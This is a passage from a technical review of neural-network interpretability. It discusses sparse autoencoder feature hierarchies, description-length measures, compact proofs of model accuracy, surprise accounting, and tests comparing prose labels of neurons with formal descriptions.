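where each dot product measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's. The score is high only if both features point towards the child's concept. The two children about time scored high, and the political one scored much lower.

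Absorption creates the opposite problem. The "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short", although the word starts with S, so activation coverage for this pair would be zero on that word. The child feature carries the parent's meaning even though the parent is inactive. A search for features that fire together would miss the relation, and a search for similar directions might miss it too, because the absorbing feature's direction mostly represents other things.

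### Dictionaries with built-in levels

Some researchers have built the hierarchy into the SAE's training. In a Matryoshka SAE, each nested part of the dictionary must reconstruct the model's internal state on its own, which encourages the smallest part to learn general features and the rest to learn details. This training does not match child features to parents, so researchers still have to identify the pairs with a measure such as coverage.

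Tree SAEs assign every feature either to a parent or to the top level, and set a child to zero wherever its parent is inactive. Training also requires each level, together with those above it, to reconstruct the internal state, and periodically moves unused children to parents with large reconstruction errors. Cao and colleagues report substantially more pairs that satisfy both conditions than in earlier SAEs, lower reconstruction error than in TopK SAEs, and performance comparable to that of Matryoshka SAEs. Some of the gain in pairs is expected, because the design enforces coverage and the training objective encourages the match in direction. Both of the misleading parents described above came from Tree SAEs. Because a child can fire only when its parent is active, a parent may become weakly active on unrelated words if this allows a useful child to fire. Even an assigned pair therefore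 needs checking before the child inherits the parent's description.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, give each general feature a small SAE with 16 or 64 child features. The small SAE runs only when the general feature fires, and only one child can be active at a time. The design follows earlier evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a general one plus a remainder, so that "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A hierarchical description likewise describes a specific feature by the general one and what distinguishes it.

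They trained it on a billion internal vectors from Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in several languages. One general feature fires on marriage, including a Serbian and a Hindi word for it, and has child features for divorce, engagement and weddings. The examples are mostly convincing, but one of the five shown for the engagement child is about a proposed tie-up with the software company Oracle. That text is not literally about marriage, and the child's extra condition may be closer to "proposed" than to "engaged". The wedding child also fires on the place name Bridal Falls.

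Muchane and colleagues report better reconstruction than a standard SAE at every dictionary size, with interpretability as good or better. Part of the reconstruction improvement could come from having more active features, because each active parent can add one active child. The method doesn't need much more computation, since most of the small SAEs are inactive on any given token.

### Splitting features further

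Levinson (2026) took nearly the opposite approach in *MetaSAEs* and tried to train features that do not break down into others. Earlier researchers had trained a second, smaller SAE on the directions of an existing SAE's features and found that many were combinations. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson trained the main SAE and the smaller one together, and penalised the main one for every feature that the smaller one could easily reconstruct.

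On GPT-2 Large, the best of nine settings reduced the average correlation between two features' firing by 7.5%. The other eight ranged from a 4.4% reduction to a 3.8% increase. The labels' average fuzzing score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance). Only 51.6% of features scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE, so the typical feature hardly changed. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

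The clearest examples are words with several uses. An ordinary SAE had one feature for "too", while the new one had separate features for "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also". The label of the single feature scored 0.727, and the labels of the separate features scored 0.681 and 0.174. For "let", three features whose labels scored 0.646, 0.273 and 0.497 replaced one whose label scored 0.641. The new features represent more specific meanings, but in these examples their labels were mostly worse at picking out the right texts.

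One reason may be that a narrower meaning is harder to describe. "The word too" is an easy rule to apply, but distinguishing its uses takes judgement. A hierarchical description could state the word in the parent and the use in the child, making it possible to see whether the child's low score comes from the word or from the added condition. No one seems to have tested on a large scale whether inherited descriptions predict firing better than separate labels.

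### Whether the families belong to the model or to the SAE

All these families depend on the dictionary researchers chose. A larger dictionary can split one San Francisco feature into eleven, and a sparser one can produce more absorption, so a detailed family tree may reflect the SAE's training more than the language model. Even SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different features. To find out which features persist across dictionaries, researchers need a way to decide when features in two dictionaries are the same.

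In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare three criteria for matching SAE features, also called latents: having the same direction, firing on the same inputs with similar strength, and changing the model's output in the same way. They prove that the first two criteria can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two features with identical directions may never fire together, and two that always fire together may have directions at right angles. Their standard measure of similar effects also requires features to fire on the same inputs, so it can score two halves of a split feature as unrelated even if both push the output in the same direction.

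Splitting shows why a single cutoff for similarity does not work. For activations, they use

similarity = E[ab] / √(E[a²] E[b²])

where a and b are the two features' activations and E is an average over inputs. If a general feature splits cleanly into parts, its similarity to each part is the square root of that part's share of its squared activation. In the San Francisco example, these values are √0.6 = 0.77 and √0.4 = 0.63. With eleven equal parts, each value is only 0.30, although together the eleven parts reproduce the original feature exactly.

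The proposed solution matches whole dictionaries at once and lets one feature correspond to fractions of several others. The San Francisco feature would correspond 60% to the travel feature and 40% to the news feature. In the absorption example above, the complete general feature would correspond 80% to its reduced version and 20% to the feature that absorbed part of it. These fractions hold only when the related features are considered by themselves, and they can shift in a full dictionary, where every feature competes for matches. The method compares features without their labels, so an explainer might describe two matched features differently.

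In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a reason to think that some features belong to the model. They assume that every internal vector is a sum of a few basic, or atomic, features from a long fixed list. Under this assumption and some conditions on the data, they prove that larger SAEs recover more of the list, starting with the most common features. In their illustration, someone with a small vocabulary might invent "sidewalktree" for the view from a window. To describe a tree in a field, this person would also need a word for the absence of a sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

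The illustration depends on trees and sidewalks sometimes occurring separately. But a special case never occurs without its general concept, as "short" never occurs without its first letter, and this makes absorption possible. Peng and colleagues extend the proof to such hierarchies. They predict that a general feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough, if the SAE appropriately limits the number of active features.

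They tested this on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different kinds of text had 26% to 59% of their features in common. With a standard method that does not look for sparse features, the overlap was usually zero and at most 15%. For hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest dictionaries. In some cases, the general features became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then easier again, as the theory predicts.

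This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that families are only a product of dictionary size. But about 30% of the features in the smaller dictionaries still have no match in at least one larger one. Embedding models may also differ from the language model layers that Chanin and colleagues studied, where the wider SAEs had more absorption. Both results could hold if those SAEs were too small or too sparse for the general features to return. Chanin and colleagues doubt that changing size or sparsity would solve the problem, but the largest dictionaries in their main tests had about 65,000 features. Repeating their first-letter test with much larger dictionaries and looser sparsity limits would help settle this.

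For now, a description of a feature family should name the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and its size. This is especially important for contrastive descriptions, because a feature's nearest relatives change with the dictionary. "San Francisco in travel writing" distinguishes a feature from one for San Francisco in local news, but in a dictionary with eleven San Francisco features, several might fit that description.

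## How long a description should be

Hierarchical descriptions use fewer words. Adding detail makes a description longer but usually improves prediction. Formulas with more concepts reached a higher IoU, and longer lists of skip-gram rules predicted attention features better. Better prediction alone can't determine how long a description should be, since a long enough list would repeat every activation. The minimum description length (MDL) principle gives a stopping point by measuring both a description and its mistakes in bits.

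### Counting the bits

The principle prefers the description with the lowest total cost:

total cost = bits to state the description + bits to correct its errors

Imagine telling someone exactly when a feature fires, when that person has the text but not the network. You send the description first, the other person uses it to predict the firings, and you then send corrections. For n tokens of which a share p fire, the list of firings costs about n × H(p) bits, where

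H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy, the average number of bits per yes-or-no answer. It is 1 when yes and no are equally common and close to 0 when nearly every answer is the same.

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens. H(0.001) is 0.0114, so listing the firings without any description takes about 11,400 bits. Rule A takes 100 bits to state and predicts firing on 2,000 tokens, 800 of them correctly. Correcting its predictions takes 2,000 × H(0.4) = 1,942 bits to identify the 800 real firings among the 2,000 predictions, and 2,745 bits to identify the 200 missed firings among the other 998,000 tokens. Rule list B takes 1,500 bits to state and predicts 1,000 firings, 950 of them correctly.

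| | No description | Rule A | Rule list B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bits to state the description | 0 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Bits to correct the predicted firings | 0 | 1,942 | 286 |
| Bits to list the missed firings | 11,408 | 2,745 | 786 |
| Total for 1,000,000 tokens | about 11,400 | about 4,790 | about 2,570 |
| Total for 100,000 tokens at the same rates | about 1,140 | about 570 | about 1,610 |

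On a million tokens, the long list gives by far the shortest total. On 100,000 tokens, the corrections are a tenth as long but the descriptions are the same length, so rule A gives the shortest total and list B is worse than no description at all. At these rates, a description starts to reduce the total at about 15,000 tokens, and the long list becomes better than the short rule at about 390,000. The best length therefore depends on how much behaviour the description has to cover. The short rule is enough for someone reading one transcript, but the longer list is better for someone who will apply the description to millions of tokens.

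Real features can be rare enough for this to matter. The Gemma 2 9B feature for forms of the word "dashboard" fires on around a hundred tokens in a sample of 3.1 million, and listing those firings would take about 1,600 bits. At 8 bits per character, a description longer than about 200 characters would use more bits than it could save on that sample.

Counting bits also limits the overfitting that longer formulas risk. With an inventory of 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them, adding a concept to a formula takes about 12 bits, so it is worthwhile only if it removes more than 12 bits of error.

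### Choosing a dictionary by description length

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle to whole SAE dictionaries. It treats an SAE as a code for sending a network's internal vectors. The sender transmits the feature activations for each token, and the recipient uses the SAE's directions to rebuild the vector approximately. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the activations plus the number needed to send the directions. The MDL-SAE is the SAE with the shortest description length among those whose error stays below a chosen tolerance.

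For the activations, they give an approximate upper limit:

bits per token = L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

L₀ is the number of features active on a token, B is the number of bits for each activation, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. Naming one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits. A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features, but naming each one takes more bits.

An SAE for GPT-2 Small with 25,000 features and 65 active per token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits to describe a token's internal vector. Each active feature needs 7 bits for its activation and 14.6 for its name. Sending the vector's 768 numbers directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is ever active. By the formula, this takes 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. The paper gives 13,993, which seems to be a slip,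 because it multiplies the two numbers instead of adding them.

The ordinary SAE still gives the shortest description, though its lead over the giant dictionary is much smaller. The comparison also favours the SAE, as the paper acknowledges, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose no information. The formula omits the bits needed to send the dictionary. At 8 bits per number, the SAE's 25,000 directions take about 154 million bits, so the SAE uses fewer bits than sending the vectors directly only after about 39,000 tokens. The giant dictionary would never save enough bits to make up for its own size.

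Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths. Small SAEs with many active features learned dots and fragments, while very large ones with few active features learned something close to whole digits from the training data. SAEs of intermediate size had the shortest description length, and their features were pen strokes that several digits share. The result comes from one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the strokes more interpretable by inspecting sample features themselves.

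The measure also shows when splitting a feature is worthwhile. Suppose concepts A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE can use one feature for each, or three features that never fire together: "A only", "B only" and "both". When A and B occur together, the three-feature version has one active feature instead of two, so training for sparsity favours it. If A and B are independent, they occur together in 1% of inputs, and the three features take 0.954 bits per input, against 0.938 for the two. If they occur together in 8% of inputs, the three features take only 0.685 bits, so the combination is worth a feature of its own.

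A general concept and its special case can be described in fewer bits as a hierarchy. The sender transmits whether "animal" is active, and transmits whether "bird" is active only if "animal" is. This always takes fewer bits than separate features for birds and for other animals, but the difference can be tiny. If 10% of inputs are about animals and half of those are about birds, the hierarchy takes 0.569 bits per input and the separate features take 0.573.

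A description must be understandable as well as short, since a compressed computer file is short but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each feature separately and combine the explanations by adding them up. They treat the activations themselves as the explanation and do not put features into words. The method helps choose a dictionary but does not set the length of each feature's label.

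### Complexity at a fixed level of accuracy

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats an explanation's complexity, meaning how much information it takes to state, separately from its faithfulness, meaning how much information it takes to correct. Statisticians add the two because they do not know the true process behind noisy data. Researchers have a network's exact weights, so they can measure an explanation's error directly, set a limit on that error, and look for the simplest explanation within it.

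In the worked example, rule A has an F1 of 0.53 and list B has an F1 of 0.95. A user who requires an F1 of at least 0.9 should choose B, and one who is satisfied with 0.5 should choose A. The number of tokens in the text no longer affects the choice, but the user has to pick the minimum F1 because the theory does not supply it.

Gauderis and colleagues apply the limit to every component an explanation covers as well as to the network's output. This excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of any component but does not let anyone reconstruct what it does. They also divide complexity into two kinds. Representation complexity is the complexity of describing the parts and how they connect, and interpretation complexity is the complexity of relating those parts to concepts the reader already has. Breaking a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only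 if representation complexity falls by at least as much as interpretation complexity rises.

Software can estimate the first cost, but the second varies from reader to reader. Gauderis and colleagues rely partly on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important regularities a capable model uses. They report no experiment testing it, and their formal results do not assume it.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, pursue short descriptions by splitting the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into small pieces, instead of splitting its activations. Training aims for each input to need as few pieces as possible, and for the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is removed. They also wrote a procedure based on description length that merges pieces into larger components, but they seldom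 used it because the pieces were usually interpretable without merging. They agree that interpretability calls for a minimum description length but leave open what kind of description should be short.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) shows mathematically that any explanation significantly shorter than the shortest program that computes a network's function must be wrong for some inputs. The length of that program is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. An explanation of the network's behaviour in a limited region can be much shorter and still accurate there, much as rule A was good enough for 100,000 tokens.

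These results concern the function a network computes, not the number of its weights, so a huge network that computes something simple can have a short and perfect explanation. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so the theorem does not give a minimum length for any particular model.

### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

A good explanation of why a network is accurate should make its accuracy easier to prove. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) grades explanations this way. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. Stating that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work but is useless. An explanation is better if it allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. *Evaluating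 Explanations* (2025) points out that short proofs and strong guarantees are conflicting aims, so researchers have to compare explanations on both together.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

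There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, but one proof needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the list 12, 40, 7, 23, it checks lists in which 40 is the largest number, 23 comes last, and the remaining places hold only copies of 40, 23 and either 12 or 7. Because of how the head averages what it reads, if the network gives the right answer for all of these lists, it must also give the right answer for the original.

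Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last, so a proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers as if they were the most harmful one. A proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each proof by the approximate number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate its guarantee.

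| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

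The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is 16 times shorter than the second and loses another 25 points. The networks themselves are no less accurate, so the lost points measure what the explanation misses or simplifies.

More faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, even among proofs of similar length. Some proofs assumed that attention depends only on the size of each number, and their guarantees were tighter for networks where this was closer to true. The clearest of these trends had an R² of 0.41, so other differences between the networks also affected the guarantees.

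The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors accumulate. Suppose each of ten steps in a calculation has an unexplained error of 10%. If the errors are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and the final error will typically be about 30%. But a proof must allow for every error pointing the same way, which gives 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, or an error of 160%. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores in a one-layer network, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial. The errors were small and had no structure that a short explanation could use.

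People also had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines an automatic method based on a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but reconstructs many layers from one set of features. Its proof treats each neuron as if only the strongest feature affected it, and counts the effect of the others as error. This error is too large to give a useful guarantee for a whole model, but the method does give a nontrivial guarantee for a single feed-forward layer.

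The same paper used the error as a training penalty on crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter model that writes stories. With a standard crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. A moderate penalty raised this to 63%, but stronger penalties made the full reconstruction worse. The penalty makes the features easier to reason about, but a guarantee for a full language model is still not feasible.

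### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks because they must rule out every unlikely coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes using best guesses instead, called heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation treats parts of a network as unrelated until someone points out a relation, and people can revise it by finding others. Similarly, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. ARC's heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number gave estimates much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs did.

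Surprise accounting grades such explanations in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation had to include. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour would still be given those facts. These terms play the same roles as proof length and the strength of the guarantee, but they share a unit.

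ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so this reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits per output.

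| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.2 | 107.2 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates in the two halves | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates in the two halves | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

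The third row shows that partial explanations can be misleading. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves almost exactly 15, so a search that added one observation at a time might discard it, even though it becomes useful when combined with the next pattern. Beam search for formulas can fail in the same way when two concepts are useful only together.

Surprise accounting, unlike MDL, measures how well a description explains the mechanism behind a behaviour. The shortest accurate description of this circuit's behaviour is "always TRUE", which doesn't explain why these particular gates behave that way. A 23-bit account of the gates is longer but explains more. Most neuron labels are like the shorter description, because they describe when a component fires and leave out the weights that make it fire.

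The bit counts depend on an assumption about what the circuit might have been. Specifying that a gate is an OR takes one bit if each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and would take more if more kinds of gate were possible. This assumption is reasonable for the circuit because ARC built it by random selection. No assumption is equally natural for a trained language model.

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the method to tiny trained networks. One has ten parameters and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. ARC's explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for four comparisons, and 22 bits for two pairs of numbers being equal to within one part in 2,048. The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. ARC defines full understanding as a total no larger than the bits of optimisation used to select the model,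 and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

ARC more or less fully understands a model with 32 parameters, but not one with 432, despite substantial effort. The larger model finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what several of its neurons calculate, but could not use this to estimate its accuracy well. Checking every case, as with the ten-parameter model, would not help, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

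ARC now concentrates on the more practical question of whether an estimate based on a network's structure is as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. The change makes sense if the goal is to estimate risks, but the new test measures the accuracy of predictions and doesn't penalize long explanations.

### Bits and reading effort

A short description can be hard to use. "Fires when the token's number in the vocabulary is a multiple of 7" takes few words, but nobody could apply it to a text without a table of the whole vocabulary. Listing the days of the week and the months takes more bits, but anyone can apply the list at once. The number of bits a label needs also depends on what the reader knows. "Arabic script" is brief because the reader knows which characters are Arabic.

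The choice of language also matters. Rao cites a theorem that changing the programming language changes a function's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. The constant does not depend on the function, so it is negligible for very complex ones. But a neuron label may be only a hundred bits long, and the constant could easily be larger than that. The choice of language may then determine which of two labels is shorter.

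*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls brevity one of the most common proxies for ease of understanding, but holds that only tests with people can measure understanding itself. Gauderis and colleagues point out that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing capacity. They suggest a newer measure, epiplexity, which assumes limited capacity.

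The best available evidence on the length of prose labels comes from tests with language models as readers. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) generated labels for 2,240 features from 28 SAEs, with instructions to use up to 15, 30 or 60 words. A model then read each label and ranked three texts by how strongly they should activate the feature. A random ranking would be correct one time in six.

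| Requested limit | Actual average length | Rankings entirely correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 words | 23 words | 57.3% |
| 30 words | 29 words | 58.9% |
| 60 words | 35 words | 60.2% |

Twelve extra words raised accuracy by about three points. The explainer exceeded the shortest word limit and used little more than half of the longest, so the experiment covers a narrow range of lengths, without very short labels or full paragraphs. Ranking accuracy does not convert directly into bits, so it is unclear whether the extra words would save more bits than they add.

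Zhang and Wang tested whether the 15-word limit explained why labels were less accurate for the quarter of features that make up the largest share of the SAE's total activation. The accuracy gap between these features and the rest stayed between 4 and 5 points at all three lengths, even with a dozen more words.

Van der Ben and colleagues tested shorter labels by limiting two explainer models to ten words. This made little difference on Pythia-160M, but on the much larger Apertus-8B, simulation scores fell for both explainers. The paper is inconsistent about detection scores, which fell on Apertus-8B according to the text but hardly changed according to a caption. Fuzzing scores seemed least sensitive to the detail in a label. The results may have differed between the models because larger models have features that need more words, but two models are too few to tell.

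Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on people, giving them labels of several lengths for the same features and measuring their accuracy and reading time. The results could differ from those for language models, which can read 35 words as easily as 23. In the survey of experts who read semantic regexes, some prose labels did worse because readers mistook an incidental detail for a requirement. Extra words that raise a language model's accuracy by three points could lower a person's by more than that.

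## Whether a formal description is better than a sentence

Someone reading a sentence that describes a component has to decide which details are requirements, and a formal description should remove that decision. The case for formal descriptions is based on the assumptions that prose leaves unclear exactly which inputs a component responds to, that a formal description has only one reading, that a single reading allows a stricter test, and that the available formal vocabulary can express what components compute. If the last assumption is false for some component, the others do not help there, because a precise description can still be wrong.

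### How far prose leaves the boundary open

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined the labels that GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL. One label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear whether the neuron should also fire on a question mark. Another, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. More than 30% of the labels contain "related to".

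They also measured how well the labels predict when neurons fire. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that OpenAI had scored at 0.8 or higher. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. To find firings that the label did not predict, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each token fit the label. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. The neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence with "Wednesday", did not fire on "Thursday", and fired on a sentence about Philadelphia that names no day. OpenAI's score did not help identify the better labels, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

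These numbers are evidence that the labels were inaccurate, not that they were vague. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from the test, so the errors are cases where the label was clear but the neuron's activation did not match it. A program that GPT-4 wrote from the same examples could have made the same mistakes. Part of the low recall may be because the test counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written the labels from strongly activating texts.

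Explainers that write in English have improved since then. *SAEExplainer* compares four sources of labels for SAE features. The table gives averages over six layers, two in each of three models. Generative accuracy is the measure from SAGE, based on whether texts written from a label activate the feature. The input score measures how well the label captures what activates the feature, and the output score measures how well it captures the feature's effect on the model's output.

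| Source of the labels | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o-mini) | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

All four sources write sentences or phrases, so the gain comes from the writer and not the format. But about half the texts produced from even the best labels failed to trigger the feature. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for neurons in image networks by generating pictures from each label and checking whether the neuron responded. One neuron had two candidate labels, and pictures of a "curly dense coat" activated it 98% of the time, while pictures of "small round beards" did so 26% of the time. The paper's labels averaged 86% in ResNet-50, against 58% for the best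 earlier method. Some of that gain may come from selection, since the new method skips neurons whose strongest responses hardly stand out and discards labels that fail the check.

Writers can also check for vague wording. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write labels from a feature's direction, and its filter's instructions warn against words such as "things" and "terms" and against broad lists.

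Sentences are open to interpretation partly because they are short, and formal descriptions can be short too. Identifying one of the 722 expert-labeled features that McCann examines takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits. The labels average three words and supply 6.65 bits, leaving 2.85 bits of uncertainty, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven features. A short regex or a one-node trie would leave the same kind of doubt.

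### Which formal descriptions have one reading

Tries, decision trees and ordinary code each have a single meaning. A logical formula has a single meaning only relative to a particular set of concept markings. Semantic regexes rely on a model's judgement to decide what fits their categories, and they matched prose on only some measures of accuracy.

A sentence also has only one reading if researchers fix the judge, because the same model with the same prompt and no randomness will always give the same answer. But the boundary of what the sentence covers then lies in the judge's weights, which are no easier to read than the component. With code, a person can work out a prediction by hand and find the line that caused an error.

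Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether words fit labels about meaning, but wrote a short matching program for labels about spelling, because the model cannot access the letters inside a token. They also considered asking explainers to write in a restricted, less ambiguous kind of English. They argue that people would need training to read it, and that an existing programming language would then be a better choice.

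### Three kinds of test

Researchers can check a description on sampled text, on inputs chosen to break it, or by substituting it into the running model, and these checks can give different results. Suppose a feature fires on 36 of the 50,000 tokens in a sample. Rule A predicts firing on "Inc" after a comma. Rule B also requires the name before the comma to start with a capital letter. In the sample, "Inc" follows a comma 40 times, always after a capitalised name, and these include all 36 firings. Both rules pick the same 40 tokens, so both have a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95.

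A researcher then writes 20 sentences with names such as "eBay, Inc", and the feature fires on 19 of them. Rule A predicts 19 of the 20 results correctly, and rule B predicts one. Substitution on the original sample would not have separated the rules, because they make the same predictions there and so change the model's output by the same amount. It would have shown whether the four false firings affect the rest of the network.

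| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on sampled text | Errors on common inputs | Errors on inputs too rare to be in the sample |
| Agreement on chosen inputs | A boundary in the wrong place | Exceptions that nobody thought to try, and how often errors occur in ordinary text |
| Substitution in the model | Errors that change the output | Errors that other components make up for, and wrong rules that give the right numbers |

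Huang and colleagues show how easily a wrong label can score well on sampled text. Suppose the label is "years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only on "2000". OpenAI's score included only five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five contains it is about 0.5%, so the label will nearly always look perfect. On sentences that contain the two years equally often, its precision is 0.5. High scores on sampled text are also weak evidence about what training produced. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with randomised components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

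Descriptions written in prose can be tested on chosen inputs, just as code can. Another version of the study of supposed reasoning features, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), required a feature to fire on reasoning, stay quiet on ordinary text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keep firing when the reasoning was paraphrased. It found no feature that met all three conditions. The test was strict enough to reject the description even though "reasoning" has no formal definition. However, a long enough search will find a counterexample to almost any description, so a counterexample means more if it resembles text the model would normally see.

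*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for a description without regard to its format. Support is weak if it comes only from selected activating examples, and moderate if the description correctly predicts unseen positive and negative examples. Stronger support requires near misses, counterexamples and a demonstration that the description separates the feature from similar ones.

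Sentences have done worst when used in place of the component they describe. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active on each token, on one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M. An explainer wrote one sentence for each feature. Given that sentence and a text, Llama 3 8B predicted the feature's activation on the last token on a scale from 0 to 10. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions to match the real distribution of activations and put them into Pythia. Pythia's loss rose about as much as when they replaced the transcoder's output with zeros.

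The labels were not specific enough. When a feature was silent, they correctly predicted silence about 80% of the time on average, which would give around 6,500 false firings per token alongside the 32 real ones. Even 99% accuracy on silent features would give over 300 false firings. That accuracy would need to exceed 99.9% for false firings to be fewer than real ones. Rescaling removed many false firings but also some correct ones.

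Formal descriptions have done better in this test, though the comparison is loose because the models, layers and baselines differ. Token-pattern graphs beat a simple baseline in GPT-2 Small, and programs could replace many attention heads with a modest loss in performance. A formal rule that was right only 99% of the time would still fail in the same way. The difference in computation is clearer. Paulo and Belrose needed 327 million model predictions for 10,000 prompts, whereas checking a trie takes almost no computation. A description with only one interpretation can therefore be tested much more, though strict testing doesn't require one.

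A substitution must also keep the description's errors apart from the SAE's. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula for this:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the model's real internal vector, z holds the real feature activations, z′ holds the predicted ones, and D holds the features' directions. If researchers replace h with the SAE's whole reconstruction instead, they also discard whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and they count the resulting error against the description.

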